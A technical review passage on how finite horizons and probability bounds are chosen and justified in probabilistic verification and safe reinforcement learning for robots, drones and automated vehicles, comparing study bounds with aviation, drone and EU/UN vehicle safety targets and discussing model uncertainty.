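In the studies of robots, drones and cars, the horizon often came from the task: the charge in a battery, the time two aircraft take to pass each other, the hours a car spends on the road. Controllers trained by trial and error (reinforcement learning) often have no such natural end point, so researchers have to pick a number of steps. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) used 10 steps for shields that protect a Pac-Man player from ghosts and a warehouse forklift from collisions. *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) used 7 steps to check neural networks that balance a pole. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) tried ten values between 6 and 200.

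| Study | Horizon | Unit | Where it sits | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younes and colleagues | 100 (7 for communication) | Time units | Formula | None |
| Lacerda and colleagues | 1,200 to 1,800 | Seconds | Model | Range of values tried |
| PRISM's *Robot Coordination* | k | Steps | Formula | Range of values tried |
| RoboStar | 100 | Moves | Model | Battery |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 900 or 500 | Seconds | Model | Mission limit |
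| Zhao and colleagues | One mission | – | Model | Mission and battery |
| von Essen and Giannakopoulou | 40 | Seconds | Model | Length of the encounter |
| Calinescu, Getir Yaman and colleagues | 90 | Seconds | Formula | A long session may distress the user |
| Eiras and colleagues | 500 | Meters | Model | Length of the road |
| Ghadhab and colleagues | 10,000 | Hours | Formula | Lifetime of the car |
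| Cano Córdoba | k, value not given | Steps | Formula | Look-ahead |
| Jansen and colleagues | 10 | Steps | Formula | Look-ahead; longer ones are uninformative, less accurate and harder to compute |
| Bacci and Parker, 2020 | 7 | Steps | Formula | What the tool could compute |
| Bacci and Parker, 2022 | 6, 7 or 20 | Steps | Formula | What the tool could compute |
| Brorholt and colleagues | 100 (6 to 200 tried) | Steps | Formula | Look-ahead; range of values tried |

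The physical reasons are the easiest to defend. Once two aircraft have passed each other, the danger from that encounter is over, and a robot with a flat battery has stopped moving. A mission limit is more arbitrary. Hoffmann and colleagues allow their drone 900 seconds to collect three objects and 500 seconds to collect two, without saying why. They also plot the probability of success against the deadline, which is more helpful than either number. Success becomes likely only after a threshold time, because the drone has to search part of the floor before it can find all the objects. With a deadline below that threshold, even a good drone would have a low probability of success.

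Only the 90-second limit for picking up a garment was based on how a person would feel. Apart from giving no reason at all, the weakest reason for choosing a horizon is that the software can't handle a longer one, because that has nothing to do with the danger. Bacci and Parker trained their pole-balancing controllers in episodes of up to 1,000 steps, then computed the probability of failure within 7 steps, less than 1% of a full episode.

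### In the formula or in the model

Von Essen and Giannakopoulou's query for aircraft, P=? [ F NMAC ], contains no time limit, but it describes a finite-horizon property because every run of the model reaches a final state within 40 steps and stays there. If all of a model's runs end this way within N steps, nothing more can happen after step N, so the probability that the bad event ever happens equals the probability that it happens within N steps.

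Some models end with probability 1 but have no fixed last step. In the board game that Volk and colleagues analyze, the die can keep landing on a fruit that the players have already finished picking, so a game has no maximum length. Once the game ends, the model stays in the same state. The delivery robot in the first section behaves the same way. For such models, the bounded probability approaches the unbounded one as the horizon grows.

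Zhao and colleagues end a mission when the wind-farm drone has inspected every turbine, when it has run out of charge, or when even a full battery would not be enough for the next inspection. Without that last rule, a drone with a worn battery could sit at its base forever, neither succeeding nor failing.

An unbounded formula causes problems when it is reused for a system that keeps running. The patrol robot in the first section would fail P≤0.01 [ F collision ] however carefully it drove. The query P=? [ F collision ] does not help either, because it returns 1 whether the robot drives carefully or recklessly.

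With a success formula, the mistake makes the system look better than it is. The dressing robot finished with probability 1 because its model let it restart after every abort. Anyone who copies a formula therefore has to check what ends a run in the original model and whether that will also happen in the new one.

For a system that keeps running, a modeller can instead limit how often the event happens. Kwiatkowska and colleagues give an example for their grid robot:

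R≤1.5 [ C≤20 ].

Here R is an expected total and C adds up the visits to the hazard, so the robot may enter the hazard at most 1.5 times on average in its first 20 steps. Unlike the F operator, which does not cover anything after the first accident, this formula counts every accident. This matters if the system goes back to work after an accident.

Putting the horizon in the formula makes it visible and easy to vary. If the horizon is a constant in the model, changing it can change the result without changing the formula, as with the Glasgow drone's limits of 500 and 900 seconds.

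### Converting between units

A probability per minute and a probability per hour can look alike on the page and mean very different things. Ireland and colleagues assume that one of their drone's rotors fails with probability 0.01 in any 60 seconds. To get through t seconds without a fault, the drone has to survive t/60 minutes in a row, so the probability of a fault within t seconds is

1 − 0.99^(t/60).

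At a constant probability of 0.01 per minute, the probability for one second is 1 − 0.99^(1/60), or about 0.00017. It rises to 0.14 for the 900-second mission limit and to 1 − 0.99^60, or about 0.45, for an hour of continuous flight. Multiplying 0.01 by the number of minutes would give 0.6 for the hour and an impossible 1.2 for two hours, because multiplication is a good approximation only while the total stays small.

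The drone exactly meets a bound of 0.01 per minute, but its risk is 45 times what a bound of 0.01 per hour allows.

The PRISM model uses a fault probability of 0.00018 per second, slightly more than the exact conversion. The difference hardly matters over a few minutes, but over an hour it raises the probability of a fault from 0.45 to 0.48. The model also has to account for how long each action takes. If the probability of a fault in one second is p, the probability of a fault during an action that lasts t seconds is 1 − (1 − p)^t. If every transition had the same fault probability, a long flight across the room would be as safe in the model as a one-second move.

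All these conversions assume a constant failure rate, meaning that a working rotor is equally likely to fail in the next second however long it has been flying. In practice the rate may vary, because a new part with a manufacturing defect may fail early, a worn part may fail late, and heat can build up during a long flight. The Glasgow drone also cannot fly for an hour without recharging, so the figure of 0.45 extends the assumption well beyond the missions the researchers modelled.

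The conversion can also reveal inconsistencies. At 0.01 rotor faults per minute, 2,000 missions averaging 137.2 seconds should produce about 46 faults. Ireland and colleagues report faults in 3.35% of their simulated missions, or 67 missions. Chance is unlikely to explain a gap that large, so the average mission time may leave out some of the time in which faults could occur.

### How far ahead shields and verifiers look

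At each step, a shield looks ahead k steps, so its horizon moves with the system. A 10-step look-ahead is therefore different from a limit on the risk of a 10-step mission, and it gives little information about the risk of a 1,000-step mission.

Jansen and colleagues give three reasons for a finite look-ahead. The first is that the probability of an accident in the long run is often 1. Their shield compares the risk of each action with that of the safest one, so if every action eventually leads to an accident, they all look equally safe and the shield blocks nothing. The second is that errors in the model add up over a longer horizon. The third is that a short horizon allows smaller models. The Pac-Man model has about 10¹² states, but over 10 steps the model checker can ignore any ghost too far away to reach the player, so it could work with many models of about a million states each. The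 largest maze still took roughly six hours on one processor core.

The shield raised the share of games won during training from 4% to 84% with one ghost, and from 4% to 40% with two. With three ghosts, the share rose only from 1% to 7%, and with four the player never won, with or without the shield. Jansen and colleagues attribute this to the 10-step look-ahead, which they say is too short to keep the player from being surrounded. That is plausible, but the mazes with more ghosts were also larger, and they report no results for a longer look-ahead that would separate the two effects.

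It is also unclear how long 10 steps are. The characters in the model move one at a time, and the shield considers each ghost separately. If each move is a step, the player makes only five of the 10 moves.

In Bacci and Parker's work on neural networks, the horizon depended on how hard each task was to analyze. Like Katz and colleagues, they divide the possible states into small regions, and the number of regions grows with every step. In their 2022 study, the horizons are typically the longest they could check in three hours: 20 steps for a bouncing ball, 7 for a car following another car, and 6 for a pendulum. They describe the ball controller as fully safe, meaning that the ball never stops bouncing, but they computed a zero probability of stopping for only the first 20 steps.

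Brorholt and colleagues provide the best evidence of how the look-ahead affects behavior. Their shield starts without the transition probabilities and estimates them as the agent explores. It allows an action if the agent could then stay safe for the next h steps with probability at least 0.95. If no action is that safe, it allows only those whose probability is within one percentage point of the highest. After training the agent, Brorholt and colleagues used PRISM to compute the probability that an episode under the learned policy would be unsafe.

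| Look-ahead in steps | Crossroads: unsafe episodes | Gravity: unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 40.1% | 47.1% | 24.61 |
| 25 | 40.1% | 21.5% | 22.16 |
| 75 | 40.1% | 6.9% | 13.55 |
| 100 | 0.0% | 4.0% | 8.27 |
| 200 | 0.0% | 1.5% | 1.24 |

In the gravity task, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can pull it in. A short look-ahead is dangerous because the agent repeatedly gets a new 5% risk allowance. If it used the whole allowance once every 6 steps, its risk over 100 steps would be about 58%. A longer look-ahead spreads the same allowance over more steps, but the agent stays away from the checkpoints and earns almost nothing.

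Much of that lost reward comes from uncertainty about the probabilities. An agent whose shield used the true probabilities and a 100-step look-ahead earned a reward of 19.86, with 4.5% of episodes unsafe. The learning shield must use the worst-case probabilities within its range of estimates, and the effect of this pessimism grows with the number of steps.

In another of the five tasks, an aircraft has to avoid a second one passing by. The results were the same for every look-ahead from 25 to 200 steps, with 8.3% of episodes unsafe, probably because the encounter is over within 25 steps. Repeating a calculation with a longer horizon is an easy way to check whether the original horizon was long enough, though a stable result can mislead, as the crossroads task shows.

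### Harm after the horizon

At the crossroads, the agent chooses between a safe road and one that offers a higher reward but can end in an accident, then follows its choice for 100 steps. In the table, results do not improve as the look-ahead increases from 6 to 75 steps, but the danger disappears at 100. A researcher who had stopped at 75 would have concluded that the look-ahead made no difference.

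The risk on the second road must come mostly near the end. If it were spread evenly, a 40.1% risk over 100 steps would mean about 32% over the first 75, and the shield would have blocked the road. With a 75-step look-ahead, the shield calculates an acceptable risk at the junction. By the time the danger falls within those 75 steps, the agent can no longer turn off. The constant-rate conversion badly underestimates the risk here, since it would turn a 5% risk over 75 steps into only 6.6% over 100, compared with the actual 40.1%.

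The car-following task in Bacci and Parker's 2022 study seems to contain a similar case. The car ahead travels at a steady 28 meters per second. The controlled car starts 3 to 10 meters behind it at 26 to 32 meters per second, and can change its speed by only 1 meter per second each second. In the worst case, it starts 3 meters behind at 32 meters per second. It would need a gap of 8 meters to slow down in time, so it hits the car ahead after about 0.84 seconds, whatever the controller does. Yet the lowest computed upper bound on the probability of a crash within 7 steps, which should hold for every starting position, is 0.031. This bound can be consistent with the worst case only if the 7 steps end before the crash.

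Their pendulum task handles this better because it counts a failure as soon as the pendulum leaves the range of positions and speeds from which it can return upright, before it falls. A short horizon can then catch a failure whose consequences come later. The car-following task could do the same by counting a failure once the gap is too small for the car to brake in time.

A controller that minimizes risk over a fixed horizon instead of the whole trip can also lower its computed risk by delaying, as the delivery robot in the first section did when it crept to reduce its risk over 50 steps. The problem gets worse if the robot replans at every step, because the horizon is then always 50 steps away. Its plan never includes finishing the trip, so it creeps all the way and collides with probability 0.0244 instead of 0.0196.

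One remedy is to require the system to reach a target without entering an unsafe state. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen, 2026) builds a shield from recorded data using the formula "¬unsafe U target", with no step limit. An agent that stalls forever does not satisfy this formula, so delay alone cannot make an action look safe. This works only for tasks that have a target, and it does not limit how long the agent may take to reach it.

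Like the parking shield in the previous section, a shield that ignores the risks the agent has already taken does not limit the total risk, even with an unlimited look-ahead. Galesloot and colleagues leave out past risk to keep the calculation manageable, as do Brorholt and colleagues. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes a shield that adds up the extra risk taken, compared with the safest policy, and allows only the safest actions once the total reaches the limit.

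Keeping a total is still not a complete solution, because a shield has information only about what actually happens. Suppose the risk limit is 0.5 and the agent reaches one of two places with equal probability, each with a safe action and a fatal one. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the places stays within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in disaster. When the agent takes the fatal action in one place, the shield doesn't have enough information to distinguish between these policies. Heck and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that no shield can always keep the risk within the limit without sometimes interfering with a policy that was already safe.

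## How were the probability bounds chosen?

Of 23 studies of robots, drones and vehicles from the previous sections, 12 set no probability bound and only report a probability or look for the controller with the best results. These 12 are PRISM's two robots crossing paths, RoboStar's floor-covering robot, Guevara and colleagues' farm robot, the three Glasgow drone papers, the wind-farm drone, the unmanned boat, von Essen and Giannakopoulou's aircraft encounters, Ma's prompting system, the robot that picks up a garment within 90 seconds, and the factory robot.

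The other 11 have some kind of yardstick:

| Basis | Study | Bound | What it limits | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Round number | Younes and colleagues | At least 0.9 (0.5 for communication) | Reaching the goal in time | None; illustrates nested formulas |
| Round number | Webster and colleagues | At least 0.95 or 0.6 | Successful handovers | Factory or laboratory use |
| Round number | Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues | At least 0.9 | Trips without a collision | Collisions cause only damage or delay |
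| Hazard analysis | Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues | At most 0.1; at least 0.9 or 0.95 | Aborting; finishing, or finishing on time | Hazard analysis for the events, none for the figures |
| Baseline | Lacerda and colleagues | 99% of the maximum, or 0.99 | Finishing on time | Being slightly less punctual allows a much higher score |
| Baseline | Eiras and colleagues | Lower than without assistance | Crashing | Comparison with the unassisted driver |
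| Baseline | Cano Córdoba | A fraction λ of the safest action's value | Avoiding a collision | None for λ |
| Baseline | Popov and colleagues | No fixed number | Accidents in 9,100 hours | Comparison with human drivers |
| Matrix or standard | Adam and colleagues | Safety integrity level 1 or 2 | Injury by UV-C light | Risk matrix and IEC 61508 |
| Matrix or standard | Ghadhab and colleagues | 10⁻⁸ per hour | Hardware failure | Car industry's safety standard |
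| Matrix or standard | *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies* | At most 0.01 | Collision between agents | US aviation guidance |

Twelve studies have no bound, three use a round number, one takes its requirements from a hazard analysis, four compare results with a baseline, and three refer to a risk matrix or an official standard. A few could go in more than one group. Lacerda and colleagues' 0.99, for instance, is also a round number.

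Only three of the 23 set a specific bound on the probability of a collision or dangerous failure: 0.1 per trip for Calinescu and colleagues' mobile robot, 0.01 for the agents and 10⁻⁸ per hour for car hardware. These bounds span seven orders of magnitude, without adjusting for their different horizons.

### Choosing a controller without a bound

*Risk Structures* (Gleirscher, 2019) reviewed work on risk-aware planning for robots and found that researchers treat risk either as a limit that a plan must respect or as a quantity to minimize. Researchers who minimize risk can produce a controller without a bound, but they still need a bound to decide whether the best controller is safe enough to use.

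For example, Stefanakos and colleagues present a curve of the best available trade-offs between risk and delay for the factory robot, with risk scores from 0 to around 4 and delays from roughly 32 to 48. A factory manager who picks a point on the curve in effect sets a limit on risk, after seeing how much delay a stricter limit would cause.

A manager who sets the limit after comparing risk with production time may see that the risk can be halved while adding almost no time, which a manager who had fixed the limit in advance might miss. But the manager is usually not the person who would get hurt, and could accept a high risk to speed up a slow production line.

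### Round numbers and hazard analyses

A PCTL requirement needs a probability bound after the P, so even an example written to show the notation has to include one. That probably explains many of the figures in the literature, such as the 0.9 in the robot and janitor example or the 0.001 that Eiras and colleagues use to illustrate their notation. These numbers are a problem only if someone copies them into a real specification.

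Webster and colleagues set a stricter bound for a factory than for a laboratory. It makes sense for the bound to depend on where the robot works, but this does not explain why the factory figure is 95% instead of 90% or 99%. Calinescu and colleagues likewise have a reason for a loose bound, but not for 0.9 in particular.

The dressing robot's requirements look more rigorous because they come from a hazard analysis, a systematic list of what could go wrong and what might follow. A hazard analysis can justify limiting a particular event, but it doesn't by itself justify the numerical limit. For example, it can show that a caught sleeve is dangerous and that the robot needs a way to give up. Justifying "at most 0.1" also requires knowing how often the robot does the task, how much harm each event does, and how much harm is acceptable.

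A bound on the probability of aborted dressing would be fairly easy to justify. If the robot dresses someone twice a day, it gives up about once every five days at a probability of 0.1, and about once every 50 days at 0.01. The person and their carers could say which of these rates they would accept. Rafiq and colleagues do not report asking anyone this.

Hazard analysis can also show that a single component needs several bounds because its failures have quite different consequences. In one of Gleirscher's examples, an airbag that goes off for no reason can injure a driver and distract them from the road. If the car is driving itself, only the shock of the airbag matters. An airbag that fails to open is dangerous only in a crash.

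### Comparison with a baseline

With a comparison, the designer only has to show that the new system is better than the old one, or nearly as good as the best possible one, and doesn't have to name an acceptable probability. This makes comparison attractive when the absolute numbers are doubtful, as they are for Eiras and colleagues' simulated driver.

A system can pass a comparison with a baseline and still be too dangerous to use. The assisted driver clearly passes Eiras and colleagues' comparison, but no one would accept a car that crashed in almost a quarter of such situations. The parking shield has a similar weakness, because it permits more risk when even the safest action is dangerous.

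Human drivers are a more demanding baseline, though which drivers to use is debatable. Accident statistics include people who were drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A careful, sober driver is safer than the average in those statistics, but estimating how much safer takes more data. European and UN officials have faced this problem.

### Risk matrices and standards

A risk matrix, which grades hazards by severity and likelihood, can supply a probability bound if it defines each likelihood level as a numerical range. The bound for a given severity is then the upper limit of the highest acceptable range.

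The matrix for the farm robot rates the hazard of a worker approaching unseen from the side in words, as "critical" and "probable", which shows that the risk must be reduced but not by how much. Adam and colleagues then use safety integrity levels, which grade a protective system by how much it reduces risk. Engineers normally start with the highest tolerable frequency of the harm and divide the present frequency by it to find the required risk reduction. If people would be hurt once a year without protection and the tolerable frequency is once in 100 years, the protection must reduce risk by a factor of 100, which corresponds to level 2.

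Adam and colleagues worked in the other direction, deriving a level from each detector's risk reduction. This grades the detector, but without a tolerable frequency there is no way to tell whether the farm needs level 1, level 2 or something better.

They do write that reducing the risk by an order of magnitude would make it tolerable. The probability of injury without a detector is above 0.1, which suggests a tolerable probability of around 0.01. A normal detector would then be about good enough, which fits poorly with their emphasis on a better one. Growers also apply the treatment weekly. If 0.01 were the probability of injuring someone during one treatment, the probability of at least one injury over 52 treatments would be about 41%, which is hard to call tolerable for an injury rated "critical".

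The study of learned communication policies attributes its 1% limit to US aviation guidance, but official aviation targets look quite different. The study sets no horizon, so the limit applies to the whole run, however long it lasts.

### Official targets for aircraft and drones

American and European guidance on certifying the systems of large airplanes (AC 25.1309 and AMC 25.1309) works like a risk matrix with numbers. The worse the consequences of a failure, the less likely it must be. A "major" failure, which noticeably reduces safety margins or adds to the crew's workload, should have an average probability of at most about 10⁻⁵ per flight hour. The limit is about 10⁻⁷ for a "hazardous" failure, which could seriously injure or kill a small number of people on board, and about 10⁻⁹ for a "catastrophic" one, which would normally destroy the airplane and kill many people.

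The last figure has a documented derivation. According to historical records, roughly one serious accident occurred per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these. New designs should do no worse, which gives a limit of one such accident per ten million hours, or 10⁻⁷ per hour. Regulators then assumed that an airplane has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and divided the limit equally among them, leaving 10⁻⁹ per hour for each.

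The number 100 is arbitrary, as the guidance states, but it is an explicit step in the derivation, so anyone who disagrees with it can replace it. The 10⁻⁹ limit applies to one type of failure, not to the whole airplane, so an airplane with 1,000 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would have ten times the intended total risk.

A 1% limit on collisions would be ten million times looser than the airplane target for catastrophic failures, even if it applied to each flight hour. The airplane target covers equipment failures and not traffic, but the gap is still a good reason to check where the 1% came from before reusing it.

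For drones, the main official method is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) from JARUS, an international group of aviation authorities. Its target for people on the ground is at most one death per million flight hours, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. JARUS aims to keep this risk comparable to the risk from crewed aircraft. An operator can meet the target partly by flying over sparsely populated areas, so the acceptable probability of losing control depends on where the drone flies. A drone that crashes once every 1,000 hours meets the target if at most one crash in 1,000 kills someone.

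The PRISM drone models in the earlier sections could not be compared with this target because they do not include people on the ground. Their probabilities of an emergency landing or a flat battery would be only the first part of the calculation needed for that comparison.

### Official targets for automated vehicles

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets conditions for approving vehicles that drive themselves without supervision. It requires them to be free of "unreasonable risk", meaning that the overall risk to occupants and other road users must not be higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations. The manufacturer must propose the acceptance criteria, using accident data, the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art where available.

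The only overall probability target is in a footnote. Based on accidents involving buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU, the European Commission suggests that 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation could be a suitable criterion for bringing such vehicles to market. The figure is indicative, and manufacturers may use other measures if they can show that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

At an average of 60 kilometers per hour, 10⁻⁷ per hour is one death per 600 million kilometers. This agrees with the hundreds of millions of kilometers that Popov and colleagues give for human drivers. Their model is one of the few whose results can be compared directly with the target. When the only source of failure is a car that overlooks one hazard in 1,000, the probability of a serious accident is 0.001 in 9,100 hours, or about 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. When driving decisions are the only source, the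 rate is about 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. If every serious accident killed one person, the first rate would roughly match the target and the second would be 13 times the target. Most serious accidents are not fatal, so the second car might also meet it.

The JRC, the European Commission's research service, notes in 2024 guidance that the 10⁻⁷ figure leaves out the performance of careful drivers and the state of the art, both of which the regulation tells manufacturers to consider where data exist. A target based on careful drivers would presumably be stricter. The JRC also suggests that manufacturers consider the public's low tolerance for crashes by automated vehicles, and that raising the standard over time may be good practice. Besides deaths, a manufacturer could count injuries, collisions or impact energy.

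The probability target applies to only part of the regulation. For common situations, the regulation specifies which collisions the vehicle must avoid. For example, a vehicle traveling at up to 60 kilometers per hour must not hit a clearly visible pedestrian who crosses in front of it at up to 5 kilometers per hour. The JRC explains that the target covers the remaining risk, mostly in rare situations where a collision may be unavoidable. The manufacturer estimates the risk in each situation, weights it by how often the situation occurs and compares the overall result with the target.

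A total can also be split into requirements for individual parts, as aviation regulators did when they divided by 100. The JRC describes a way to do this for failures that happen only when several things go wrong at once. For example, if a car hits an object only when two sensors both miss it, each sensor can miss one object in 1,000 and the car will still miss only one in a million. The one-in-1,000 requirement is much easier to test, but it is sufficient only if the sensors' errors are independent.

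The target is also hard to check by counting deaths. Under the EU's small-series scheme, manufacturers could register at most 1,500 vehicles of one type per year. If each operated for 3,000 hours a year, a fleet that exactly met the target would cause 0.45 deaths a year on average. A fleet three times as dangerous could easily go a year without a death.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) adds requirements for automated valet parking, as a step towards lifting the limit on vehicle numbers for that use. It leaves the 10⁻⁷ footnote unchanged and adds no new probability. Parking vehicles may go no faster than 30 kilometers per hour. They must avoid all collisions with anyone or anything in their path, whereas Cano Córdoba's parking shield allows some risk of a collision. The approval authority decides what counts as passing each test.

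The newest international rules set no overall numerical safety requirement. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN forum on vehicle standards approved the first global regulations for fully automated driving in June 2026. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, found that the January draft contained no quantitative performance requirements. Instead, the manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that any remaining risk is below an unreasonable level. Some of the UN rules are not yet in force. According to a United Nations notice (2026), the regulation for countries that recognize each other's vehicle approvals will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months of July 30, 2026.

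The UN draft also requires an automated vehicle to be as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer organization, objected that this comparison is insufficient without objective criteria for measuring it. It also called for independent evaluation of safety cases, warning that otherwise the manufacturer alone might decide whether a vehicle is safe enough. Finally, it asked for companies to report how far their vehicles drive, because crash counts mean little without the distance driven.

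One reason not to fix a number is that good data on careful drivers are scarce. Another is that a single figure could be too strict for one kind of road and too lax for another. But without a number, a regulator would find it hard to notice if two manufacturers made equally persuasive safety cases for vehicles with very different risks.

| Field | Target | Unit of exposure | Harm | Derivation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
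| Large airplanes | 10⁻⁹ | Flight hour | One type of catastrophic system failure | Accident history, divided among 100 failures |
| Drones (SORA) | 10⁻⁶ | Flight hour | Death of a person on the ground | Comparison with crewed aircraft |
| Automated vehicles, EU | 10⁻⁷ (indicative) | Hour of operation | Death of any road user | EU accident data |
| Automated vehicles, UN | None | – | Unreasonable risk | Comparison with a competent and careful driver |

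All three numbers are hourly rates derived from accidents or risks that society already tolerates, so they are also baselines, expressed as absolute numbers. None of the 23 studies derives its bound this way.

### A limit of 0.1 next to a limit of 10⁻⁷

The dressing robot may abort with a probability of at most 0.1 per session. The EU's indicative target for automated vehicles is 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. To compare them, assume that a dressing session takes 10 minutes, so the robot can complete six in an hour of operation. At the limit, it would abort an average of 0.6 times an hour. (Multiplying is correct here because the target is also an average number of events per hour. The probability of at least one abort in the hour would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or about 0.47.)

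The limit on aborts is therefore 6 million times higher than the target for deaths, or 6.8 orders of magnitude. The assumed session length makes little difference. The gap would be 6.0 orders of magnitude for one-hour sessions and 7.1 for five-minute sessions.

The robot's bound can be millions of times looser than the car's without the robot being millions of times more dangerous, because an aborted session usually just leaves someone partly dressed and annoyed. A robot that aborted as often as its bound allows would still meet the target for deaths if no more than one abort in 6 million were fatal and nothing else about the robot killed anyone. Applying the car's number to the robot's aborts could even do harm, since aborting is a precaution.

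## How far can the computed probabilities be trusted?

Volk and colleagues describe model checkers as computing a probability "up to some precision guarantee". For a bounded property, the numerical error is little more than rounding, but errors in the model can affect the result far more. Correcting the model of the handover robot BERT 2, for example, lowered its modelled success rate from almost 100% to 88%.

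A model can contain wrong probabilities or leave out something that matters. Wrong probabilities are easier to handle, because a modeller who is unsure of a number can enter a range.

### Ranges instead of single numbers

An interval MDP gives each uncertain transition a lowest and a highest probability. The recursion from the first section still works, but at every step the model checker also selects the worst probabilities within these ranges. A second calculation uses the best probabilities, and the two results are the lower and upper bounds on the probability that the property holds.

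Suppose the owner of the delivery robot knows only that its collision probability per step is between 0.001 and 0.003. The probability of a collision within 10 steps is then between 0.0065 and 0.0193, so the owner cannot tell whether the robot meets the bound of 0.015. The single estimate of 0.002 gave 0.0129, which met the bound. To obtain even a range this wide with 95% confidence, the owner would have to watch about 7,700 steps and see about 15 collisions.

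*Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (2026) describes a standard way to derive such ranges. Because all the ranges must be correct at once, the modeller divides the permitted chance of error equally among them. For 95% overall confidence in a model with 40 uncertain transitions, each range needs 99.875% confidence.

The choice of formula for the confidence bound matters most for rare events. If an event never happened in 200 trials, Hoeffding's inequality gives an upper bound of 0.136 on its probability. At the same confidence level, the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact binomial distribution, gives an upper bound of 0.036.

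### A car that brakes when it sees an obstacle

Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, tested whether a range computed this way contains the real probability. In the driving simulator CARLA, a car approaches a stationary red Toyota Prius. It brakes only when YOLO11, a neural network that finds objects in images, detects the Prius, and how hard it brakes depends on its speed and distance. The safety property requires the car to stay more than 5 meters from the Prius.

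To measure the detector, they drove the car towards the Prius 500 times at a constant 6 meters per second, starting about 210 meters away. This gave 181,000 data points, each recording the distance and whether the detector saw the Prius. They then built the model in three steps:

1. They divided the distance into bins and calculated the detection rate in each.
2. They replaced each rate with a Clopper–Pearson range.
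3. They widened each range to allow for the detection rate changing within the bin.

The third step is needed because a car at the far end of a bin is less likely to detect the obstacle than one at the near end, and this difference is lost in the average. To estimate it, Cleaveland and colleagues fitted a logistic (S-shaped) curve to all the data. In an earlier experiment with an artificial detector, the true detection rate was 0.62 at 30 meters and 0.50 at 35. If the average for that bin were estimated to be between 0.54 and 0.58, the method would widen the range by 0.12 on each side, to between 0.42 and 0.70.

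They combined these ranges with a model of the car's movement and checked the result in PRISM. For comparison, they ran 500 tests in CARLA in which the car started 50 meters from the Prius at 20 meters per second. The car crashed in 330 of them, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.62 to 0.70 for the collision probability. The high crash rate makes the test informative, since 500 runs with a good brake might have contained no crashes.

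| Model of the detector | Did the computed range contain the measured interval? |
|---|---|
| Full method | At every bin width |
| Without the third step | Only with narrow bins |
| Single estimates | Never |
| Ranges taken directly from the logistic curve | Not with narrow bins |

The model with single estimates also produced a range, because the car's movement between bins involves open choices, but that range was in the wrong place. The full method's final range can be too wide to be useful, either because wide bins need a lot of widening or because narrow bins contain less data.

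The guarantee depends on the assumption that, within each bin, the logistic curve changes at least as much as the detector's true detection rate. Cleaveland and colleagues report that this largely held in their tests and leave a theoretical study for later. The assumption is somewhat doubtful, because the last row of the table shows that the same curve did not reliably describe YOLO11. A smooth curve will miss a sharp dip in the detection rate at one distance.

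The method also treats the data points as independent. At 6 meters per second, the car recorded about ten images a second, so each drive contributed around eight very similar images to a 5-meter bin. If the detector tends to miss all eight or none, the data contain less information than their number suggests, and the ranges should be wider. Cleaveland and colleagues also measured detection at 6 meters per second but tested the brake at 20. On a real road, motion blur or the car's nose dipping under braking could make detection worse at the higher speed.

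### From simulated images to real ones

Because the detection data and the crash tests came from the same simulator, the comparison can't show whether the results apply to a real car. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2022), in *Testing Rare Downstream Safety Violations via Upstream Adaptive Sampling*, left camera images out of their simulation because simulated images differ noticeably from real ones. They used real traffic photographs to train a small network to predict whether a detector would see a vehicle. The network's 14 inputs describe the vehicle's type, position and rotation, and how much of it is hidden. The inputs don't include weather or time of day, although they acknowledge that both affect detection.

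A computed failure probability can be far too low if it assumes that errors are independent. In one example, a detector that is 99% accurate processes 20 images per second, and the car crashes if the detector misses an obstacle for a full second. If the misses are independent, the probability of 20 in a row is 0.01²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. But if glare causes the first miss and lasts for a second, the other 19 follow, and the probability is 0.01, which is 38 orders of magnitude higher.

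Innes and Ramamoorthy ran 10,000 ordinary simulations of their own braking scenario and saw no crashes. They then used importance sampling, which makes failures artificially common in the simulation and corrects for this afterwards. A simple version estimated the crash probability at about 10⁻⁴⁸ from 100 runs and 10⁻⁴⁴ from 1,000. Their improved version gave 5 × 10⁻¹⁵. The improved method is clearly better at finding likely crashes, but none of these estimates is a believable crash rate for a real car, because problems such as a dirty lens are much more likely than that.

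### Accidents that have never happened

The braking data contained many missed detections, but for some accidents there are no data. *Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (2026) explains that a finite number of observations can't rule out an unseen transition with a tiny probability. Without a step limit, a guarantee is therefore impossible in general unless the modeller knows which transitions can occur or how small their probabilities can be.

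A finite horizon makes the problem manageable, but it still requires a lot of data. If no accident occurs in N independent steps, the probability of an accident per step is below about 3/N with 95% confidence. To support a limit of 10⁻⁶ on the probability of an accident over 100 steps, the robot would need to complete about 300 million steps without one.

Bayesian methods can work with less data because they also use a prior, which is what people believed before they saw the data. As with the dressing robot, the estimate is a weighted average of the prior and the data, but choosing the prior is difficult.

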